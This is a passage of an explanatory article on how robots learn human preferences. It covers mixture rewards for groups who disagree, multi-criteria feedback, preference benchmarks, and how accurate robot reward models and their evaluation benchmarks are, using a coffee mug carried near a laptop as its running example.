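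Twelve people then used FLEX, the adding method and the removing method, typing five corrections for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the other two for understanding their intent. It also did significantly better than the adding method, but not the removing method, on task performance and avoiding unintended effects. The differences in ease of use were not significant.

FLEX does not use what a correction implies about weights. The correction "Stay even further away from the laptop" adds no new feature, so the robot can learn the extra distance only from demonstrations.

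### The usual reason or this person's reason?

A language model tends to suggest reasons that are common in the text it learned from. Suppose someone wants a robot to keep their coffee mug to the right because their cat sleeps on the left side of the table, next to the laptop. If the language model is given the mug, the laptop and the detour, it will probably suggest that the person wants to protect electronics. If the laptop later moves to the right, a robot acting on that reason will carry the hot coffee over the cat to avoid the laptop.

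The experiments with GIFT answer part of this objection. The purpose of the backpack task could be to pack art supplies or reading material, and the purpose of the drawer task could involve valuables or electronics. In each case, the language model inferred a purpose that was closer in meaning to the true one than a generic statement was. GIFT also did better than the same language model when it was not given a purpose, so the demonstrations provided information beyond the model's ordinary assumptions.

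But the researchers chose these purposes, and all of them are familiar. GIFT also instructs the language model to name categories instead of particular objects, which makes it harder to represent someone who cares about one irreplaceable laptop but not about electronics in general.

The six test cases in Masked IRL included some stranger preferences, such as wanting the robot to stay close to the laptop while carrying coffee. When the instruction was just "Laptop", the language model had to use the demonstration to work out whether the person wanted the mug near the laptop or far from it. However, the average of 76.4% doesn't show whether the odd preferences were harder to recover. The test also covered only what the person wanted and not their reasons for wanting it.

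The FLEX study can't settle the question, because participants corrected the robot towards preferences the researchers had set in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Broadening "laptop" to "electronics" was therefore always right. According to the paper, the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

To test this directly, researchers could ask people to write down their reasons before the robot learns anything, then use scenes in which those reasons and the usual ones favour different routes. Similarly, the robot could use the language model's guess to choose the next comparison, which may be safer than building the guess into the reward. For the mug, that would mean moving the laptop to the right and asking the person which route they prefer now. This would require one extra question, and the cat's owner would still choose the right side.

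## What if people have several criteria, or disagree?

So far, one person with settled preferences has ranked the mug trips. In a shared kitchen, some people want their coffee quickly and others want it carried slowly, and one person may want both speed and safety.

### One score for a divided group

Suppose the arm can deliver the mug at three speeds along the same route. Half the people who compare the trips are in a hurry, and the other half worry about spills. The table gives invented scores for each group, followed by a single reward fitted to everyone's pairwise preferences.

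| | Quick | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a hurry | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People worried about spills | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Single reward for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People in a hurry choose the quick trip over the slow one 88% of the time, and people worried about spills choose it 12% of the time. The average is 50%, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only by giving both trips the same score. The other pairs also split evenly. The single reward therefore matches nobody's preferences, and it would be the same if nobody cared about speed.

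If 60% of the people are in a hurry, the reward for the quick trip is about 0.3 higher than for the slow one. A policy that maximises this reward takes the quick trip every time, including for the 40% who prefer the slow one.

### Several rewards from the same rankings

In their 2021 paper, Myers and colleagues fit several rewards at once, along with the share of answers that each one accounts for. This is called a mixture. For two rewards, the probability of a ranking is:

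P(ranking) = share 1 × P(ranking under reward 1) + share 2 × P(ranking under reward 2)

The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a ranking under each reward. With the scores above, someone in a hurry ranks the trips quick, medium, slow 49% of the time, and someone worried about spills does 2% of the time. If each group provides half the rankings, the mixture gives this order a probability of 26%, and an anonymous ranking in this order has a 95% chance of coming from someone in a hurry.

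The system therefore doesn't need to know who gave which ranking. Myers and colleagues wanted this because grouping rankings by person wouldn't always separate different preferences. For example, a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when late.

Anonymous pairwise comparisons can't reveal the two groups in the coffee example, because every pair splits 50:50. Rankings of all three speeds can, because the order quick, medium, slow and its reverse each appear 26% of the time, while the other four orders each appear 12% of the time. If nobody cared about speed, each of the six orders would appear 17% of the time.

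Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in 2016 how long rankings must be to guarantee that unlimited data will determine the rewards in a mixture, except in unusual cases. Myers and colleagues extended the result to rankings of only part of a larger collection. If each ranking contains K trajectories, the guarantee covers mixtures of up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! rewards. The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 to the result.

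| Trajectories in each ranking | Rewards the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 1 |
| 6 or 7 | 2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6 |

A four-way ranking is therefore too short for the guarantee to cover even two groups. Myers and colleagues used rankings of six. Shorter rankings may still work in some cases, as the coffee example suggests. In one simulation, the method learned five rewards well from rankings of six, although the guarantee covers only two at that length.

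Engineers also have to choose the number of rewards in advance. In a simulation with five true rewards, Myers and colleagues tried fitting one, three, five and seven. Only the single-reward model did significantly worse, so guessing too high seems safer than assuming that everyone agrees.

### Where should the banana go?

The researchers tested their method by having a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base, put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf was for fruit but already full, so the robot might knock something down. The top shelf had some space but usually held cooked meals, and the roomy bottom shelf held toys. The 351 recorded trajectories covered every combination of three shelves, three speeds, three places to grip the banana and 13 places to put it.

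Twenty-six people took part online in 13 pairs. Each pair ranked 40 sets of six videos. For each set, the system chose at random which of the two people answered, and the learning algorithm had no record of who it was. The study used the first 30 rankings to compare two ways of choosing the sets and kept the last 10 for testing. Choosing the sets expected to be most informative made learning faster at first, but after 15 rankings, choosing at random gave nearly as good results.

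The evidence that modeling people's rankings requires two rewards is weaker. Myers and colleagues measured the average log probability each model gave to the test rankings, so numbers closer to zero are better. The mixture scored −4.70 and a single-reward baseline scored −5.21, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). In a simulated moon-landing game, where participants were told either to land softly or to stay in the air, the mixture did clearly better, scoring −5.91 compared with −8.23 for the baseline.

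The baseline was easy to beat, though. It used only the top choice from each ranking and fixed the scale of the reward in advance. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 720 possible orders the same probability would score −6.58, and in the game the baseline did worse than that. A separate simulation with 100 pairs of artificial judges gives better evidence for the mixture. The mixture's error fell as the number of rankings grew, while the single reward's typical error stayed roughly constant.

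A mixture also doesn't identify which reward applies to the person the robot is serving now, so the robot may still have to ask.

### Letting people name their criteria

One person's criteria can also conflict. Suppose a robot picks up toast with its fingers and puts it neatly on a plate, then on a second run uses a spatula but drops the toast. The second run is more hygienic, but the first has the better result, so the question "Which is better overall?" has no obvious answer.

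Freeform Preference Learning, the method by Torne and colleagues, replaces that question with several narrower ones:

1. An annotator watches videos of two complete runs side by side.
2. The annotator names the criteria that matter, such as speed or hygiene, or uses a list prepared for the task.
3. For each criterion, the annotator marks one run as better or both as equal. The researchers leave the equal answers out of training.
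4. A reward model trains on the remaining answers. It receives camera images from the run and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?"
5. A policy trains on the recorded runs along with their scores on each criterion. To use the policy, an operator requests a score for each one.

The reward model applies the Bradley-Terry formula separately to each criterion, so it can score the slow mug trip higher for safety and the quick one higher for speed without contradiction. Because the criteria are written in words, one network can also learn from annotators who use different terms for the same criterion, such as "fast" and "speed".

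For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of runs using criteria they invented themselves, and gave 1,477 answers under 41 different labels. The researchers then trained the policy on five criteria: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating. The other three real tasks used prepared lists of criteria.

The table shows average success rates for a real Franka arm, with 20 test runs per method on each task. The two imitation methods copied recorded movements, and the second also used the robot's own successful runs. The two "overall preference" methods trained their policies the same way as Freeform Preference Learning but used a single reward. One received as many pairs of runs as Freeform Preference Learning, and the other received roughly as many answers.

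| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful runs added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, similar number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

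Torne and colleagues report a gain of 38 percentage points (75% versus 37%) on the four real tasks. The closest competing method on average was imitation with successful runs added, which learns only from whether a run succeeded.

The cube task makes Freeform Preference Learning's average lead look somewhat larger than it should. The robot had to put a cube in whichever of three bowls the operator named, and a policy trained on one overall score can't take that request as input. The other methods succeeded about a third of the time, as a robot picking bowls at random would. Without this task, Freeform Preference Learning averages 73% and the best competitor 40%, which is still a large gap. Extra answers don't explain the gap on the toast task, because the second overall-preference method had 1,492 answers and succeeded in only 10% of runs.

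The simulated results are more mixed. When the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them, Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of runs and the better overall-preference method in 79%, a difference well within the uncertainty. In the second task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although all the fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. The policy trained on separate criteria learned to combine speed with the right-hand peg and took 253 time steps on average, while the overall-preference policies took more than 390. The same policy could also switch to the left-hand peg on request.

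Judging each pair of videos on several criteria takes less time per answer, because the annotator watches the pair only once. Torne and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.85 times per answer, so an annotator who gives five answers per pair still spends about 2.7 times as long on it as on a single overall judgement.

Separate criteria don't remove every disagreement. If two annotators have different ideas of good plating, the model averages their answers on that criterion, just as a single reward averages overall preferences.

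### Turning criteria into a decision

A robot still has to choose one movement, so the criteria have to be combined, usually as a weighted sum. In *MO-VLA*, Yang, Wu and Jing (2026) train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining. They start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that is built on a vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into movements. A language model converts the user's wording into weights. For example, "Open the drawer carefully" becomes 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety.

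Suppose the quick mug trip scores 10 for efficiency and 4 for safety, and the slow one scores 6 and 9. If efficiency has a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7, the quick trip totals 5.8 and the slow one 8.1, so the robot chooses the slow trip. Swapping the weights changes the totals to 8.2 and 6.9, so it chooses the quick one.

A weighted sum can also exclude a reasonable compromise. If a medium trip scores 7.5 for efficiency and 6 for safety, no weights give it the highest total, even though it is safer than the quick trip and more efficient than the slow one. Someone who wants at least 7 for efficiency and at least 5 for safety would choose it.

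MO-VLA's rewards come from formulas, not rankings. The efficiency formula rewards finishing the task and penalises each time step, while the safety formula rewards small, smooth movements. The word "carefully" changes the safety formula's weight, but it can't make the formula account for the laptop.

Designers also choose which combinations of weights the policy trains on. For language models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee and Cho, 2026) proposes shifting training towards the combinations that the current policy handles worst, so that common combinations don't crowd out difficult ones.

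### Do robots follow a preference they are told?

Learning several criteria helps only if the policy can act on them. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a policy follows a person's preferences separately from whether it completes the task. The benchmark contains 312 simulated tasks and 37 individual preferences, which the robot receives in words. Eight preferences concern the motion, such as avoiding an area; 14 concern a skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle; and 15 concern the user's habits, such as protecting table surfaces.

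Each run gets a satisfaction mark of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, which drops to 0 if the task fails. The table shows the results for π0.5, the best of six VLAs before any training on these preferences.

| Kind of preference | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| User's habits | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| All three kinds | 66.7% | 37.9% |

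For motion and skill, satisfaction is almost exactly a quarter of task success, as it would be if every successful run scored 1/4. The policy was probably doing the task in its usual way and ignoring the preference.

Training on demonstrations of the preferences raised overall satisfaction to 82% in familiar scenes, but satisfaction was only 28% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in new layouts. After learning two preferences separately, the policy satisfied both together in 25% of tests. After learning preference A alone and A combined with B, it never satisfied B alone.

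The benchmark's preferences are all predefined and stated in words. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 290 preferences and 5,000 test cases for testing whether models can infer preferences that nobody states. In each case, a model sees three demonstrations of a simulated user's behaviour, then plans a new task from a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple". The current version of the paper tests models from 2026.

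The main tests cover preferences about objects, places (such as storing eggs in the fridge or the pantry), and the order of steps. GPT-5.5, which received written logs of the actions, named the right preference in 85.3% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received images from the videos, did so in 57.7%. Different models received the logs and the images, so the gap doesn't only reflect the added difficulty of video, but the other strong models given logs also scored above 83%.

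Without the demonstrations, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 82% for choices of object and place, and from 78% to 19% for the order of steps. Common sense is often enough to guess where people keep their eggs, but it is little help in guessing which chore they do first.

When GPT-5.5 was told the preference, its plans for choices of object and place were almost perfect. On average, they needed 0.14 changes to match the reference plan, compared with 6.07 when the model planned directly from the demonstrations. For the order of steps, the plans still needed 9.8 changes to match references of about 36 steps. These are results for written plans, however, and the π0.5 results show that a policy controlling an arm can complete a task while ignoring a preference stated in its instructions.

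### Can a language model stand in for a crowd?

People are slow to answer, so researchers might ask a language model to stand in for them by playing several personalities. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) compared such answers with people's answers. It used 210 household situations written for a companion robot, each with a choice of behaviours such as offering comfort, staying quietly nearby or going to charge. One hundred people gave 4,000 responses, and seven language models, each playing 16 personalities, gave 23,520.

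People chose an average of 4.68 different behaviours per situation, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. This comparison uses equal numbers of responses from people and each model, so the larger number of model answers doesn't affect it. The most popular human choice received an average of 51.5% of the votes. GPT-5.6 Sol's most popular answer matched an individual person's first choice 41% of the time and was one the person had explicitly rejected 12% of the time.

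A reward model trained on these simulated judges would probably underestimate how much people disagree. But some of that disagreement may come from individuals changing their answers. When the questionnaire repeated one situation, only 43 of 99 people gave the same first choice again. One repeated question isn't enough to tell whether the other 56 had stopped paying attention or found two behaviours about equally good.

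The study also separates what people prefer from what they accept. In one situation, a robot had a low battery and a task due in about 25 minutes. Eleven of 16 people wanted it to charge. Twelve of 17 said that quietly keeping someone company would also be appropriate, but only one made it their first choice. When people disagree, a behaviour that most find acceptable may be a better default than one that a slim majority loves and the rest reject, but a ranking doesn't show which behaviours people find acceptable.

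### Whose ranking counts?

Suppose nine people in an office rank the three mug speeds. Four rank them quick, medium, slow. Three rank them slow, medium, quick. The last two rank them medium, slow, quick.

| Rule | Chosen speed |
|---|---|
| Most first places | quick |
| Beats each alternative by a majority | medium |
| Fewest last places | medium |
| The laptop's owner, who likes it slow, decides | slow |

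All four rules use the same rankings, and a larger sample wouldn't show which rule is right. Engineers may choose a rule without noticing. A reward model trained only on people's favourites would score the quick trip highest, while one trained on all the pairs would score the medium trip highest.

The training loss also gives every answer equal weight, so someone who ranks 300 sets of trips has 30 times as much influence as someone who ranks 10, unless the engineers correct for it. A visitor who sits next to the robot but never fills in a questionnaire has no influence.

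Fitting a separate reward for each person and adding them up doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ana picks the quick trip over the slow one 95 times in 100, and Ben picks the slow one 73 times in 100. Ana's reward is 3 points higher for the quick trip, and Ben's is 1 point higher for the slow trip. The sum favours the quick trip by 2 only because Ana answered more consistently, though Ben may care far more about coffee spilling on his keyboard than Ana does about speed.

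Rankings can measure how one person trades speed against safety if the options force them to give up some of one for the other. But someone has to decide, rather than measure, how much of Ana's time is worth a given risk to Ben's laptop. LIBERO-PeRM's scoring also required such a decision, and it puts completing the task ahead of any preference that conflicts with it. In an office, laptop owners might prefer a fixed rule that the arm never carries liquid above a keyboard, however many colleagues are in a hurry.

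## How accurate are current robot reward models?

A reward model's accuracy depends on whose judgements researchers compare it with and how they count its mistakes, so the same scores can look good on one measure and poor on another.

### From pairs to full orders

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 for no relation. Kendall's version is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of incorrectly ordered ones. Spearman's version depends on how many places each item is from its correct position. For four items without ties, it is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squares of these distances. Exact recovery counts a ranking as correct only if every item is in its correct position.

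The table applies these measures to the mug trips, which the person ranked A, B, C, D.

| Model's order | Pairs right | Kendall | Spearman | Exact order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A, C, B, D | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | no |
| B, A, D, C | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.6 | no |
| D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 | 0 | −0.2 | no |
| D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 | −1 | −1 | no |

A model that guesses gets half the pairs right, averages 0 on both correlations, and finds the exact order once in 24 tries.

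A model can have high pair accuracy and still get many full rankings wrong, because a ranking of four contains six pairs and one wrong pair makes the whole ranking wrong. If a model swaps two neighbours in every ranking, its pair accuracy is 83% and its exact recovery is zero. Even at 95% pair accuracy, up to 30% of the rankings could be wrong. A model that compares each pair separately, with an independent 10% chance of error, gets all six right only 53% of the time.

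Whether a ranking error matters depends on how the reward model is used. A robot choosing one of four planned trips only needs the model to rank the best one first. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, a model that ranks them A, C, B, D still leads the robot to choose the best trip.

*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the strict measure to image editing. In its test set, EditReward-Bench, a model gets credit for a group of edited images only if it correctly judges the relation between every pair in the group. The table shows how quickly scores fall as the groups grow.

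| Images in the group | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.8% | 57.5% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 38.5% | 39.9% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 12.8% | 12.2% |

The scores for random guessing are lower than the 50%, 17% and 4% expected when ordering two, three and four images without ties, probably because ties are allowed. The four-way set seems small, since most of its percentages match a whole number of correct answers out of 148 groups. GPT-5 would have got 19 of those groups right.

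Wu and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by favouring groups whose images had similar scores, and their experts also disagreed about some of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was 0.66 on how well an edit followed the instruction and 0.61 on visual quality. The results therefore illustrate the measure well, but they aren't a basis for predicting how often a robot reward model would recover a person's ranking of four trips.

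### Grading the end of a run

Many robot reward models grade runs instead of ranking them. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to grade the final state of a run from 1 to 5 using video of the whole run. A 1 means no visible change towards the goal, and a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet. A 5 means that the final state meets every requirement, so all four mug trips would get a 5.

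Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot on the stove", which the robot hadn't done. They also cut successful videos short. AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the resulting grades. The researchers also added recordings of natural successes and failures from RoboArena, which people had scored.

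The test set, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 runs by 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. A person checked every grade, and the researchers discarded any that failed, which makes the labels more trustworthy. But the person only had to confirm a proposed grade, and might have chosen a different one if they hadn't seen it first.

The table shows how far, on average, selected models' grades were from the correct ones, so lower numbers are better. A model that always gave a grade of 3 would have an average error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common.

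| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, although the others date from 2025. Its accuracy varied between robots, and its average error on a two-armed robot was 1.39.

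Training on artificial failures accounts for much of the overall result. Without it, the 4B model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the full test set but stayed at about 0.80 on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs to train on a wide variety of failures. However, they made many of the test examples by the same procedure as the training examples, so the model may have partly learned to recognise that procedure.

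RoboReward 8B's grades were accurate enough to train a real robot arm. Training with them raised the arm's success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person supplying the reward, the arm reached 75% and 90%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had a larger grading error, it reached only 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. All of these tasks have a clear end state, so the results don't show whether the reward models capture how people want the arm to move.

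### Agreement with people's ratings

A judge that gives both grades and comparisons often contradicts itself. It might give mug trip A a 3 and trip B a 4, then prefer A when comparing the two directly. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (*TrustRoboReward*, August 2026) found such reversals in 20% of their training pairs. The labels came from GPT-5-mini, which had judged robot videos and also written answers to questions about those videos.

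The researchers trust the comparisons and change the grades as little as possible to fit them. Where neighbouring grades contradict the preferred order, the method replaces them with their average and rounds the result. Trips A and B would both get 3.5, which rounds up to 4.

This removes every reversal from the training data, partly because equal grades don't count as a reversal. Trips A and B now have the same grade even though the judge preferred A. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method passes any systematic error in the comparisons on to the grades. It also needs comparisons without cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Cycles were rare here because each group contained at most three items, but they would probably be more common in groups of four or more.

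Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the edited data and compared its scores with people's ratings of 1,000 test instances. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Model | Single scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRoboReward | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Both models match people's rankings well above chance, but far from perfectly. Even a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in people's rankings unexplained. The share due to model error depends on how closely two people's ratings would match. The gaps between the models are small. If each correlation uses all 1,000 instances, its standard error is between 0.02 and 0.03, so TrustRoboReward's lead of 0.04 on single scores is weak evidence that it is better.

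The instances came from a test set that mixes robot runs with answers to questions about videos, so the correlations measure more than agreement about robot behaviour. They also don't test whether the model recognises how a person prefers a task to be done.

Reward models look more accurate when they are tested on pairs of robot runs. On pairs labelled as a win, a loss or a tie, TrustRoboReward agreed with the labels 83% of the time, compared with 82% for its teacher, GPT-5-mini, and 58% for RoboReward 4B. But RoboReward had trained only on grades, so comparing runs was a new task for it. When the models graded single runs, RoboReward 8B did slightly better than TrustRoboReward, scoring 78 out of 100 compared with 76.

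### A benchmark of natural failures

A video of a robot failing a task can look very different from a video of a success paired with the wrong instruction. RRM-Bench-1K, published in November 2026, uses recordings of robots running learned policies, including their actual failures. It is part of the survey of robot reward models by Liang and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed ROBOMETER. The benchmark contains 1,117 videos of 52 tasks, performed by five types of robot and recorded by up to three cameras.

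Annotators went through each run frame by frame and marked when the robot completed a step, failed at one or undid one. A program then turned these marks into a task-state score, which measures how much of the task is done at each moment. The score can fall, unlike one based on elapsed time. In one run, a robot puts books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, so the score drops to zero.

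Four suites, or groups of test videos, cover cases in which a run can mislead a reward model.

| Suite | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot makes the right motion without the intended effect | It wipes the table with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot uses the wrong object, place or order | It puts a product in the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | The robot achieves something and then loses it | It knocks over the shelf it has just filled |
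| Visibility | The camera misses the decisive evidence | It puts something in a drawer, but the wrist camera sees only the drawer's front |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialised reward models, including versions of ROBOMETER and RoboReward, and seven are general-purpose VLMs. The last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

Most of the 27 models were not trained on human preferences between robot runs. The specialised models learned mainly from timestamps, success labels, progress labels and automatically constructed comparisons, although a few also used grades from people. The general-purpose VLMs received only a prompt. The results therefore can't show how well a model trained on people's rankings would perform.

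The benchmark also tests only whether the robot fulfils the task, so its results show how well models capture intent about the outcome or the task's requirements, such as the right basket or a necessary order of steps. They do not show whether a model could learn how someone prefers the task to be done, such as by taking a longer route around a laptop.

### Picking out the finished run

The best models are good at choosing among full runs. Liang and colleagues checked on 28 tasks whether the run with the highest final score was also the one that came closest to completing the task.

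| Evaluator | Most complete run chosen |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% |
| Jev 1.14 | 75% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 75% |
| Random choice | 44% |
| TOPReward | 38% |

Reward models can also help select training data. When the researchers kept the 10% of runs with the highest final scores, 100% of the runs chosen using ROBOMETER's scores were fully complete, compared with 93% using RoboReward's and an expected 47% if the runs were chosen at random.

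The models differed much more on 34 failed runs from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites. Liang and colleagues counted the failures that scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. These made up 3% of the runs for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for ROBOMETER, but 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B. With only 34 runs, the small differences among the best models mean little, since 3% is one run and 6% is two, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss for that reason.

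A reward model also has to score the robot on what the person asked for, even when the robot could have done more. Liang and colleagues tested this by having evaluators score the same run under a full instruction and a narrower one. When the robot had finished the narrow task but not the full one, the run should have scored higher under the narrow instruction. It did in 68% to 90% of cases with the general-purpose VLMs, but in only 29% to 38% with the four Robo-Dopamine models. Those four models' scores apparently depended more on the robot's activity than on the limits of the request.

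### Noticing when a run gets worse

A model can give a correct final score without detecting each mistake as it happens. To test this detection, the researchers compared moments one second apart and asked whether the task state had risen or fallen. The videos contain 17,381 such changes, including 1,702 falls.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because 90% of the changes are rises. A program that always answers "rising" would be 90% accurate without watching the video, while the best evaluator was 87% accurate. The researchers therefore report two figures for falls. Precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

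F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives results for one camera view at a time. The general-purpose VLMs either scored the whole sequence of frames or compared two neighbouring frames.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 74% | 24% | 0.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames | 33% | 36% | 0.34 |
| VLAC-Cut | 28% | 27% | 0.27 |
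| Flora-Rewarder | 17% | 47% | 0.25 |
| ROBOMETER | 18% | 26% | 0.21 |
| RoboReward 4B | 21% | 4% | 0.07 |

Even the highest F1 here is poor. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole sequence, its warnings were usually right, but it missed three out of four falls. Flora-Rewarder found nearly half of the falls, but most of its warnings were false. RoboReward found almost none, although it selected finished runs well. Its five grades are too coarse to reflect most changes from one second to the next.

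About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% follow a drop or a failed release. Only 54 follow a placement in the wrong location, but these are especially relevant to intent because the motion looks successful. The general-purpose VLMs detected 4% to 35% of them when comparing two frames, and at most 6% when given whole sequences. Some specialised models did better, but none detected more than half. In one run, a robot drops a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score keeps rising to full completion.

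The models responded more clearly when a robot lost something it had achieved. ROBOMETER detected 55% of these losses and one Robo-Dopamine model detected 68%, but the 66 losses come from only seven runs. In one run, a bookshelf fell over, and the scores from five of the nine models plotted dropped to almost zero. Two models ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

These failures are easy to miss with value-order correlation, a popular measure of whether a model's scores rise over time in successful videos. Scores that simply tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1. RoboReward scored 0.81 on this measure despite finding only 4% of the falls. Liang and colleagues also looked at 131 runs in which the task state either fell at some point or ended below completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than the task state in most of these runs.

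### When the camera misses the evidence

For the Visibility suite, annotators labelled each camera view by whether it showed enough to judge the task. Liang and colleagues then compared evaluators' Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls, on a good and a poor view of the same run. Of the 26 evaluators that could work from one camera, 24 had a lower Macro-F1 with the poor view. The largest drop was 0.13.

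In one successful run, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which never showed the bottle opener going in. A score that low normally means the robot failed, but here it reflects the camera's limited view. A policy trained on such scores would receive almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

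All the tested interfaces required evaluators to give a judgement, with no option to report insufficient evidence. The human raters in Christiano and colleagues' study could answer "cannot compare". On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of their two-frame comparisons.

The VLMs may still have been able to recognise the problem. The prompt for comparing two frames explicitly prohibited abstaining and told them to choose "closer" or "further" even when the evidence was ambiguous. When the same VLMs scored whole sequences of these videos, their scores barely changed. That is reasonable if a video shows nothing relevant, but the test counted it as an error. A fairer test would let the model answer "cannot tell" and check whether it did so mainly on the poor views. It would also have to penalise unnecessary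 abstentions, since a model could otherwise avoid every mistake by always abstaining.

Extra cameras can supply the missing evidence if the model has a separate input for each view. On videos recorded by three cameras, adding two views raised Macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.10 for the four Robo-Dopamine models, and adding one view raised it by 0.05 for SOLE-R1. All five models did better with a poor main view plus additional views than with a single good view. Flora-Rewarder received the views as tiles in one image and didn't improve.

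Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain may come from an unfavourable baseline. The models are designed to take three different images, but in the single-camera test the researchers filled all three inputs with the same image. The results also depended on which camera filled the main input. When the researchers reran 18 clips with a different main camera, the models' answers changed more often than in reruns with identical input.

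## How do the scores change what the robot does?

A trained reward model only produces scores, and engineers still have to use those scores to change the policy. The usual methods place different requirements on the scores. Some researchers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preferences.

| Method | When scores come in | What the scores have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | at every step of practice | the size of differences, including for new behaviour |
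| Filtering or weighting recordings | once, before the policy imitates them | order for filtering, size of differences for weighting |
| Conditioning the policy on a score | before imitation, then as a request | the same meaning in every scene |
| Choosing among sampled actions | every time the robot acts | which candidate is best |
| Training directly on preferences | never | nothing, but the preferences must be right |

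### Four scored trips

Suppose a robot has planned all four mug trips, and the reward model gives them the totals used earlier: 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.5 for C and −0.5 for D. The simplest rule, called best-of-N selection, is to take the trip with the highest score. With these four trips, the robot always takes A.

A softer rule picks a trip at random but favours high scores:

P(trip) = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all four trips)

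T is the temperature. Lowering it magnifies the differences between the scores.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, these are the Plackett-Luce probabilities for a person's first pick. The robot would rush the mug over the laptop one time in 20, because the model predicts that people would pick that trip first one time in 20. Few people would want a robot to copy this inconsistency when it delivers coffee. Some variety is useful during practice, however, because a robot that only made trip A would give people nothing new to compare.

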